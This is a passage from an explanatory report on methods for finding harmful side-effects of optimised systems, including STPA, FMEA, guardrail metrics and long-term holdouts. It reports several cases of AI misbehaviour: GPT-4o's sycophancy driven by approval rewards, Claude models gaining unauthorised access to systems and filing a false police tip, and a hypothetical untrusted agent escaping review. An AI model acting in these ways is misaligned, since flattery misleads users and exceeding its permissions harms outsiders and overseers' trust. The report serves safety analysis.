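Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The company's managers give the ranking model its target and the moderators their rules. The model chooses clips and autoplay starts them. Information comes back through viewing logs and complaints from account holders. Each controller depends on a set of assumptions about what it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. The ranking model, for instance, treats a playing clip as a watched clip, and an account as one person. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a gap. Here, no line runs from the man in the clip to the moderators, because the complaint form requires an account.

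In the third step, the analysts work out when each instruction in the diagram could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities: a controller may fail to give a necessary instruction, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it going for too long or too short a time. The analysts must state the circumstances, since starting another clip is harmless at lunchtime but not when the viewer has fallen asleep. They record the problem even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail.

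| Unsafe control action | Type | Side-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay goes on starting clips after the viewer has dozed off | Lasts too long | The noise wakes the viewer, who loses sleep |
| Moderators remove a false accusation two days after the model began promoting it | Too late | The accused man loses his job |
| The model puts pregnancy clips at the top of the feed when a relative picks up a shared tablet | Harmful when given | The relative learns something the viewer had kept private |

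Minutes watched would rise in the first two cases and might not change in the third.

The last step is to find out why each unsafe action might happen. Autoplay continues because the app has no signal that distinguishes a sleeping viewer from an attentive one, and the nightly retraining then counts those minutes as interest. Stopping autoplay at midnight may therefore be a poor safeguard, since it does nothing for a nurse who sleeps at noon after a night shift. Requiring a tap after every few clips would come closer to addressing the cause. The accusation stays up because its victim can't complain and because moderators handle complaints in order of arrival, however fast a clip is spreading. The tablet reveals a secret because the model is built for one person per account. Analysts also look for correct instructions that don't take effect, as when a viewer presses stop on a phone but the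 television keeps playing.

A missing signal can also change how people behave. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a halt, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals would not have fixed the cause. A video feed that never ends may remove a similar cue, and an analyst who blamed late nights on weak self-control would overlook it.

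*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal procedure for finding causes, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established alternative that starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, the analyst writes down what it should do, how it could fail, and the cause and effect of each failure. The analyst scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. If the video service's filter missed a dangerous stunt, that failure could score 9, 4 and 5, which gives 180. A thumbnail that fails to load might score 2, 6 and 1, which gives 12, so the company would work on the filter first.

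Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) may never list autoplay waking a sleeping viewer, because autoplay has done its job by starting the next clip. Slides published by INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, assign scenarios that are "unreliable but not unsafe" to FMEA and those that are "unsafe but not unreliable" to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The thumbnail belongs to the first group and autoplay to the second. But the boundary depends on how the analyst describes the function. If autoplay's function were to start the next clip *if the viewer wants it*, waking the sleeping viewer would be listed as a failure. FMEA can therefore find harm done by a working system, but only if the description of the system's function rules that harm out.

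The scores can rate very different harms equally. A possible death that is very unlikely and easy to detect could score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, and so could a common annoyance, at 2 × 5 × 2. STPA avoids false precision by leaving out likelihood, but a company with forty unsafe control actions then has little basis, other than the importance of the losses they lead to, for choosing which to fix first.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning software, describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

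### Whose losses count

The results of STPA also depend on the losses that analysts choose at the start. According to the handbook, management, government regulations or customers may define these losses, and the man in the clip belongs to none of those groups. An impact assessment can correct this omission. It is a structured record of whom a system could affect, how, and what the company intends to do about it.

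The assessors first list the affected parties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the engineering standard IEEE 7010, whose list for self-driving vehicles includes passengers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The video service's list would include viewers, the people they live with, channel owners, people who appear in clips, and the moderators who have to watch the worst clips.

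The assessors should then consult people from each group, because they know things the company's staff would have to guess. Someone who has been falsely accused online could say how soon a removal must happen to help. A person with insomnia could explain why they would dismiss a bedtime reminder. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that consulting people in this way leads to fairer descriptions of the problem, but they find that methods for doing it systematically remain limited or little used.

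A good assessment also records foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designers didn't intend but could predict. A channel might post accusations to harass a rival, or fans might play a clip on hundreds of phones overnight to push it up the ranking. Some unintended uses involve no malice, as when a parent leaves a toddler with the feed all afternoon. For each use, assessors need to record who would be harmed, how the company would notice, and what it would do. Most organisations do not list misuse systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Databases of past incidents can suggest entries, but many rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicised harms rather than the most common or serious ones.

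### Attacking the system and simulating its users

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people try to make a system do harm. Testers at the video service could upload invented accusations against a willing colleague to a private copy of the app, with the name misspelt or shown only as text on the screen. They would see whether the filters caught the clips and how high the model ranked them. One clip that gets through proves the weakness exists. If the filters catch every clip, the company learns less, because a real harasser may try something the testers didn't think of. Neither result shows how often real users would attempt such uploads.

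Test conditions can also make a system look safer than it is. Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluators may give an AI model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will, and that small changes in the wording of a request can alter the results.

Simulation replaces users or their surroundings with a model, so developers can test rare or dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them. For example, a simulated viewer who has the same chance, *p*, of stopping after each five-minute clip watches 1/*p* clips on average. If autoplay lowers the chance of stopping from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10, an average late-night session grows from 4 clips to 10, or from 20 minutes to 50. If it lowers the chance only to 1 in 5, the session grows to 25 minutes. The company can learn from the simulation that the chance of stopping is worth measuring, but not what that chance is.

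A simulation also can't reveal an effect that its designers left out. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) points out that a predictive system may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how developers train it. A ranking model could do this by steering viewers towards tastes that are easier to forecast. If the simulated viewers have fixed tastes, this harm can't appear in any run of the simulation.

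### How well the methods work on machine learning

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who developed or evaluated such software. They then carried out the analyses themselves at three stages of the product's life, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

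| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining several models into a product | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence, since the researchers did not try to make either list exhaustive, but the totals do not support the claim that STPA finds many more problems. Twelve of FMEA's 22 entries for training data had clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups, so the software would serve artists from those groups badly. STPA found this problem too, as well as problems between teams that FMEA did not find, such as specialists handing over their filtering requirements too late for anyone to use them.

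The researchers present the study as a proof of concept. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to another, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The failures they were predicting had not yet happened, so they checked their findings against published research. The study therefore can't show what share of the real hazards either method found.

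The paper shows how a systematic analysis can leave out a prominent harm. The six losses the team chose were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Artists' income was not among them, although the paper's background section mentions artists' worries about their livelihoods. The analysis of training data also began after the images had been collected, so it did not cover how developers obtained them. All 15 artists had used image generators in their work, and artists who refused to might have named different losses.

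*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier interviews that help to explain why companies seldom use these methods. The researchers spoke to 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and spent about five minutes introducing each method. The participants liked the methods' structure but doubted that their employers had the skills or incentives to adopt them. One found it very difficult to get people to "write down a model of the entire system", which is STPA's second step. Another said there was no way to know whether a future risk was 10% or 90% likely, which makes FMEA's scores hard to fill in. Participants also said that their existing tests, including adversarial ones, could not capture diffuse and long-term harms.

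The interviewees had no safety-engineering experience and were giving first impressions, whereas proper STPA training takes about 40 hours of practice, according to Thomas. The interviews are therefore better evidence about companies than about the methods. Rismani and colleagues also cite Martelaro and colleagues, who studied eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

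The most encouraging practical result is from a pilot at Google, cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services. A company notices and records its own outages, so it can check an analysis against them, but it has no comparable record of harm to outsiders.

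Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical case in which an AI company lets a software agent run experiments inside its network without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The analysis identified dangers such as a human reviewer passing malicious work as safe, or staff shutting the agent down too late. Mylius found that STPA could reveal causes that unstructured discussion might miss. This shows that analysts can apply the method to advanced AI, but because the case was hypothetical, it can't show how much harm the method would prevent. At the time, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way to find hazards.

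Researchers have also adapted STPA to learned software. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives guidelines for harms other than death, injury and damage to property or the environment. *RL-STPA* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns how to act from rewards. The original steps need reinterpretation there because they assume parts that an engineer designed. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how effective such adaptations were or how widely they applied, and the studies above do not settle that question.

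### Harms that no early test will show

Some harms are too rare for a small trial to detect. If autoplay seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of a service's two million viewers, about 200 people would be harmed, but a trial with 500 volunteers would have a 95% chance of finding no cases. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6%, so there could still be up to about 12,000 cases among all viewers.

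Other harms appear only when many people use a system at once. A clip about a secluded beach does no damage when 500 testers see it, but if two million viewers see it in a weekend, thousands may visit the beach. Similarly, a single stalled driverless car would have been only a nuisance during San Francisco's power cut, but many stalled at once.

People also adapt. Once channel owners learn that their income depends on minutes watched, they will put the interesting part at the end, and a test on last year's clips can't show what they will make next year. Viewers may give up other evening habits, so a feature they could easily switch off in the first week is harder to do without after a year.

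The setting in which a product is used may also change. A phone manufacturer could put the video feed on its lock screen, where people would see it whenever they checked the time. The video company would be the provider and the manufacturer the deployer, and perhaps neither would test the combination. The problem is worse for general-purpose AI models. As Ziosi and colleagues note, developers often assess these models early, but many serious harms emerge only after other companies have built the models into products and released them widely.

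Developers can find more side-effects before a full release by considering how use of the system might grow, how people might adapt to it and how it might be reused, and by running a live trial with a small share of users. Their methods may still miss serious harms, so developers who report finding none should also state what those methods could not have detected.

### Recognising a poor assessment

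Readers without technical knowledge can often judge an assessment by checking who suffers the losses in it. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews asked how far they should protect the company's interests and how far those of users and society. It is easy to favour the company. In Mylius's demonstration, all six losses fall on the AI company, from stolen intellectual property to fines, although Mylius adds that a full analysis might consider other stakeholders. A weak entry for the video service would read: "Risk: bad publicity about sleep. Likelihood: low. Response: prepare a statement." That response could protect the company from bad publicity without improving viewers' sleep.

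A stronger entry in the assessment would name the people at risk, the cause and the result that would stop the release. For example, the company could commit to withholding autoplay if, in a two-week randomised trial, volunteers with insomnia slept on average at least 15 minutes less with it than without it. The company has to choose the threshold before it sees the data, or it can always find a reason to accept the result. If no finding could have delayed the launch, the assessment had no influence on the decision.

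Someone must also have the power to act on the finding. Some practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that review could be optional for product teams, and that the people who assessed a system might have no authority to change it. One said the work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Outside assessors don't necessarily solve this, since the developer may choose and pay them, set the scope of their work, and be able to block publication.

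Other signs of a weak assessment are easy to check for. Every entry may describe a broken part, with none covering the side-effects of the system working as its designers intended. The document may mention affected groups without recording whether anyone spoke to them. It may leave out its assumptions, such as one viewer per account, so nobody knows when they stop being true. It may also be out of date. An assessment of the video service from before the company added autoplay does not cover viewers who fall asleep.

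## Finding side-effects in a system already in use

After release, a company can measure harms that it could previously only predict. It usually does this with an A/B test, a randomised trial that compares the old and new versions on live users over the same days. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most tests last two weeks or less.

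A short test on users works well for finding harms that are common, appear quickly and affect the users themselves, if someone has chosen to measure them. Harms that lack even one of these features need other methods.

### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a second measurement that can block a change even when the proxy objective improves. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses them. Before a test, the team names the success metrics it hopes to improve and the guardrails it must protect. For each guardrail, it sets a margin, the largest worsening it will tolerate. The change passes only if the data rule out a worsening larger than the margin.

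This guardrail is stricter than a test for significant harm. Suppose the invented video service tests autoplay and sets a margin of five minutes' lost sleep a night. It estimates a loss of two minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of seven to a gain of three. An ordinary test finds no significant harm because the interval includes zero, but the guardrail blocks the change because the loss could be as large as seven minutes, which exceeds the margin. A company could pass the ordinary test by running a trial too small to detect anything, but such a trial would usually fail the guardrail.

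A larger trial might narrow the interval to a loss of between one and three minutes. Autoplay would then pass, although it almost certainly reduces viewers' sleep. Spotify adds a separate test for any deterioration, which would flag that loss.

Guardrails also block harmless changes by chance. If each of five guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, and their results are independent, the change passes all five only 33% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend making each test more sensitive, which requires more users in the trial. If each of the five guardrails passes a harmless change 96% of the time, the change will pass all five at least 80% of the time. If a company doesn't make this adjustment, its teams have a good reason to ask for fewer guardrails.

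### Choosing a guardrail that doesn't repeat the proxy

In one example from Spotify, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played. That guardrail would detect music displacing podcasts, but not a listener staying up until three in the morning playing both, because both numbers would rise.

Retention, the share of users who come back, has a similar weakness. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. If the video service optimised minutes watched and used daily return as its guardrail, the guardrail would seldom block anything.

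A simple check is to suppose that a particular harm has already happened and work out what each candidate metric would do.

| Candidate guardrail | Autoplay runs while viewers sleep | A popular clip falsely accuses a man |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per session | Rises | Rises |
| Viewers who return the next day | Little change | Little change |
| Complaints from account holders | Little change | Little change |
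| Sleep that viewers report | Falls | No change |
| False accusations that reviewers find in a sample of popular clips | No change | Rises |

Only the last two would warn the company, and each covers a single harm.

A company can also check a metric by deliberately making its product slightly worse for a few people. Microsoft did this with its search engine, Bing, in an experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Users who got poorer results put more effort into refining their searches, and their visits declined only gradually. A team that treated extra searching as a sign of interest would have thought the product had improved. This method is suitable only when the harm it causes is mild and reversible.

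Broad measures of wellbeing are more independent of the proxy, but they are hard to use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* finds that changes to ranking seldom affect wellbeing or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. Failing to detect an effect on wellbeing is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The paper also finds that ranking changes can alter how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, so the video service would learn more by asking "Did the app keep you up later than you wanted last night?" than by asking how satisfied viewers are with their lives.

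A guardrail measured on viewers can't be relied on to protect the man in the clip, because people in both groups can watch the accusation and pass it on. A comparison between the groups may show no difference, however badly the accusation harms him. To measure such harm, the company has to randomise something other than viewers. For instance, it could send a random half of the clips that name a private person to a moderator before promoting them, then compare how many views false accusations receive in each half.

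### How many users a rare harm requires

Suppose the autoplay trial described earlier had 10,000 volunteers instead of 500 and still found no cases of serious harm. If each person's chance of harm is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the trial can rule out only higher rates at 95% confidence. Among 500 million users, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 150,000 people harmed. In general, a trial of *n* people with no cases cannot rule out rates up to about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

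The calculation assumes that the company would notice every case. If it would notice only one in ten, the limit rises to about 30 in 10,000, or 1.5 million people.

Many harms also occur without the system, so the company has to detect an increase over the baseline. For a harm whose rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the approximate number of users needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

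The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives roughly 235,000 users in each group. The company would then expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. With 10,000 users in each group, it would expect one case and two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000, requires nearly 800,000 users in each group.

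A firm that sells software to a few hospitals will never have that many users. A large platform has them, but its logs may not record the harm, and completing the trial above would let about 24 extra people come to harm. If the harm is serious, the company should plan to stop the trial early if cases accumulate. It can also track a more common precursor, such as viewing after 2 a.m. by people who have said they have insomnia. But a precursor is itself a proxy, so the company needs evidence that it leads to the harm.

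### Harm that takes longer than the test

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users that stays on the old version for months or years after everyone else has moved to the new one. The company needs to set the group aside before release, because taking the new version away later may not undo its effects, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

Practitioners mostly trust short tests to show whether an effect is good or bad. The workshop participants agreed that effects rarely switch from one to the other over time. Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them.

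But the exceptions include changes to content quality, where optimising for engagement is likely to do damage. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer filters against low-quality material such as clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group.

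These findings concern activity, which the companies wanted to predict. They don't show whether short tests also predict users' welfare, and a holdout that records only activity will miss lost sleep however long it runs. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on long-term effects is scarce. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad tests early, so they know less about how harmful effects develop.

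Short tests also over-represent heavy users and leave out anyone who is inactive during the test. A viewer who deleted the video app because it was ruining her sleep would not appear in the next test.

Holdouts also have drawbacks. The Facebook group saw two years of extra clickbait. Product changes accumulate, so after a year a difference between the groups may reflect dozens of them. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, observes that companies end most long holdouts without having learned anything. It recommends them only when there is a clear question to answer, such as when users' responses are likely to change over time. A holdout would therefore suit a feature that could gradually change people's sleep.

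### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. The company published its explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times.

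OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also changed the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

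Engineers built many versions and narrowed them to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Return visits had by then become an important measure of success at the company. But if people enjoy flattery, it will raise thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and return visits together, so the A/B test had the same weakness as the reward signal and could not correct it.

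OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions without exposing users to it, also looked good. None of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The warning came from staff who tested the model by talking to it, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI's account and the reporters' differ on how specific the testers were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users.

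The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

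The rollback returned users to a version from late March, called GG, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. A trial that compares a new version with GG can show only whether the new one is worse, so an equally sycophantic version would pass.

Signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases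 show that OpenAI needed to look for psychological distress, but not how many crises would have occurred without the chatbot. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain cases that developed over months.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over poor behaviour even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

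GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI figures in which GPT-5's main version scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Researchers at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, but that it still failed to notice harmful patterns over a long conversation.

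OpenAI also started to measure distress among its users, and found that 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. More than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this is about 560,000 people. The figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, so it doesn't measure harm caused by the chatbot. A randomised trial could come closer to measuring that harm. By the formula above, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million users in each group to detect a 10% rise, from 7 to 7.7 in 10,000. A rise of that size would affect some 56,000 people a week, and few other companies have enough users to detect it.

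The pressure to raise the proxy continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Safeguards also need live trials, because they can have side-effects too. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds, gently telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

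The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. When one of these users opened the feed between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips, which made them more likely to appear. The bonus stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Everyone else kept the ordinary ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group.

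Late-night use was 14.75% *higher* in the group assigned to the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the bonus affected only the additional 16% who received a reminder, those people nearly doubled their late-night use, which would be a remarkably large response to one short clip. The comparison between the full groups doesn't depend on that assumption. The groups didn't differ among people who never opened the app at night, as expected if the randomisation and the bonus worked properly.

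Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and then the difference disappeared. Late-night use was still between 3.6% and 6.9% higher in the eight weeks after the reminders stopped.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's responses to the reminders. On their account, it had rarely shown celebrity content to some viewers who would have liked more, so it had little data to correct the mistake. The bonus put a celebrity in front of these viewers, and their responses provided the missing data. The recommender then updated its estimate of their tastes and built a more appealing feed, which kept them watching after the bonus ended.

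The platform's logs give this explanation some support. After the campaign, the assigned group's feeds contained relatively more clips about games (3.9%) and anime (2.5%), and fewer about books (−2.4%) and cars (−1.8%). Recommendations rose most in categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity clips before the experiment. Luo and colleagues also report that the share of celebrity content rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, as their account predicts, but the differences between those groups of users are small enough to be due to chance.

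If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, users should have become especially likely to watch celebrity-related clips when the feed offered them. Instead, they became more likely to watch almost every kind of clip, with no clear link to celebrities. They also didn't watch more live streams, as they might have if they had become more attached to the platform in general. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out advertising. Another possibility is that people who stayed up later for any reason gave the software more late-night viewing to learn from, although something would still have had to keep them up.

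The same recommender served both groups and trained on data from both, so what it learned from the assigned group may have changed the other group's feeds. This would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller than the true one. Any A/B test of a system that learns from all its users has this problem.

The study shows that the campaign failed at its own aim, but not how much harm the extra viewing did, because it didn't measure sleep or wellbeing. The platform could have reported a success if it had counted only how many people watched a reminder. If the invented video service wanted to add a bedtime reminder, it should judge the trial by late-night viewing and keep a holdout group for at least two months. It could also exclude responses to the reminder from the nightly retraining, though Luo and colleagues did not test this.

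### Audits, complaints and incident reports

A company's own experiments can measure only what the company decides to look for. Outside sources can reveal other harms, but each leaves some people out.

| Source | What it finds best | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Patterns across many cases, such as a bias against one group | People absent from the auditors' data |
| Complaints | Obvious faults, quickly | People who can't complain, don't know the cause or like the product |
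| Incident reports | Serious single events | People whose harm is gradual, or that nobody traced to the system |

Auditors can recruit their own participants, as Milli and colleagues did for their audit of Twitter, but this leaves out anyone who doesn't volunteer. They can also use the company's records, but then the company decides what they see. Even so, the prospect of an audit can make a company search its records more carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The scan found three. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, the company discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. A much wider search,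 of about 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as serious.

Complaints brought a quick response in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI decided on a rollback within two days of the full release. But the people who complained had recognised the flattery, while those who believed it were more likely to send admiring emails, like the ones Altman received in March. A company that counts only complaints will therefore miss harm that users experience as a benefit. Complaint totals are also hard to interpret, because they fall both when a product improves and when the complaint form becomes harder to find.

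Third parties may not know they have anything to report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms and getting round restrictions on data. In one case, on 18 July 2026, a model used a website to submit a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police, so it did little damage, and Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". But neither the police nor the victim's family could have complained about a tip they had never seen. A company whose system acts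 on outsiders therefore has to search its own records for harm to them and tell them promptly.

Comparing two sources can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose reviewers at the video service find 100 false accusations in a random sample of clips, and complaints have separately identified 80. If 20 are on both lists, complaints caught a fifth of those the reviewers found. If they also caught a fifth of all false accusations, there are about 400 in total, and the company has not found 240 of them. The estimate will be too low if the accusations that reviewers find are also the ones most likely to draw complaints. For example, neither list will include accusations in a language that no reviewer reads and that the complaint form doesn't support.

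## Trading the objective against its side-effects

After measuring a side-effect, a company has to decide how much of its objective to give up to reduce the side-effect. Suppose the invented video service has tested four settings for its ranking model and autoplay. For each setting, it measured viewing time and counted long late-night sessions, which it treats as a sign of lost sleep.

| Setting | Minutes watched per user per day | Long late-night sessions per 1,000 users |
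|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 |
| B | 47 | 18 |
| C | 44 | 12 |
| D | 38 | 10 |

Each step down the table costs viewing time and prevents some late nights, so the measurements alone don't identify the best setting. Let *M*(*x*) be the minutes and *H*(*x*) the sessions under setting *x*. The company could use any of three rules:

- Set a price, λ, on each session and choose the setting with the highest *M*(*x*) − λ*H*(*x*).
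- Set a cap, *c*, and choose the setting with the most minutes among those where *H*(*x*) ≤ *c*.
- Set the slack, δ, which is the loss of minutes it will bear, and choose the setting with the fewest sessions among those where *M*(*x*) ≥ *M*max − δ. Here *M*max is the most minutes that any setting achieves.

### What each number decides

With a price, the scores are as follows.

| Price in minutes per session | A | B | C | D | Choice |
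|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 37.0 | A |
| 0.3 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 40.4 | 35.0 | B |
| 0.6 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 36.8 | 32.0 | C |

The company would choose D only if it gave late-night sessions a weight above 3, because moving from C to D reduces viewing by six minutes per user and prevents only two sessions per 1,000 users. A weight of 0.3 means the company would give up to 300 minutes of viewing, spread over 1,000 people, to prevent one long late-night session.

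A cap of 15 sessions rules out A and B and selects C. Slack of 10% allows a loss of five minutes, which leaves A and B, and selects B because it has fewer sessions.

The penalty, the cap and the slack are all value judgements for the accepting authority to make. Research can show how a long late night affects people the next day, but not how many minutes of other people's entertainment would justify that effect.

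A company that leaves the harm out of its objective is still making a judgement about it. If it maximises minutes alone, it chooses A, as it would if it gave the harm a weight of zero. It has acted as if sleep were worth nothing, even if its managers feel they have declined to value it. Any other choice also implies a weight. A company that picks B acts as if avoiding each session were worth between 0.25 and 0.5 minutes, whether or not anybody wrote that down.

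The rules differ most when the harm is serious. If harm only incurs a penalty, enough extra viewing can justify any amount of it. A cap prevents that, but it ignores harm below the limit. Small changes to the cap can also have large effects. Lowering it from 12 to 11 moves the company from setting C to D, and a cap of 9 rules out all four settings, so the company would have to redesign or withdraw the product. Slack reduces harm only as far as the permitted loss of viewing allows.

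A penalty weight can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose engineers add a setting E, with 45 minutes and 15 sessions. The cap of 15 and the slack of 10% would both select E, but no penalty weight would. B scores higher than E at any weight below about 0.67, and C scores higher than E at any weight above about 0.33, so at least one of them always beats E.

These calculations treat the session counts as exact. If the estimate for C is 12 but the data are compatible with 17, the company can't be confident that C meets a cap of 15. It can require the data to rule out a breach, as Spotify does with its guardrails. A company can also set a cap and let software find the penalty for the side-effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this by raising the penalty after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones until the rate of harm meets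 a stated target.

### Slack for a robot that dirties the rug

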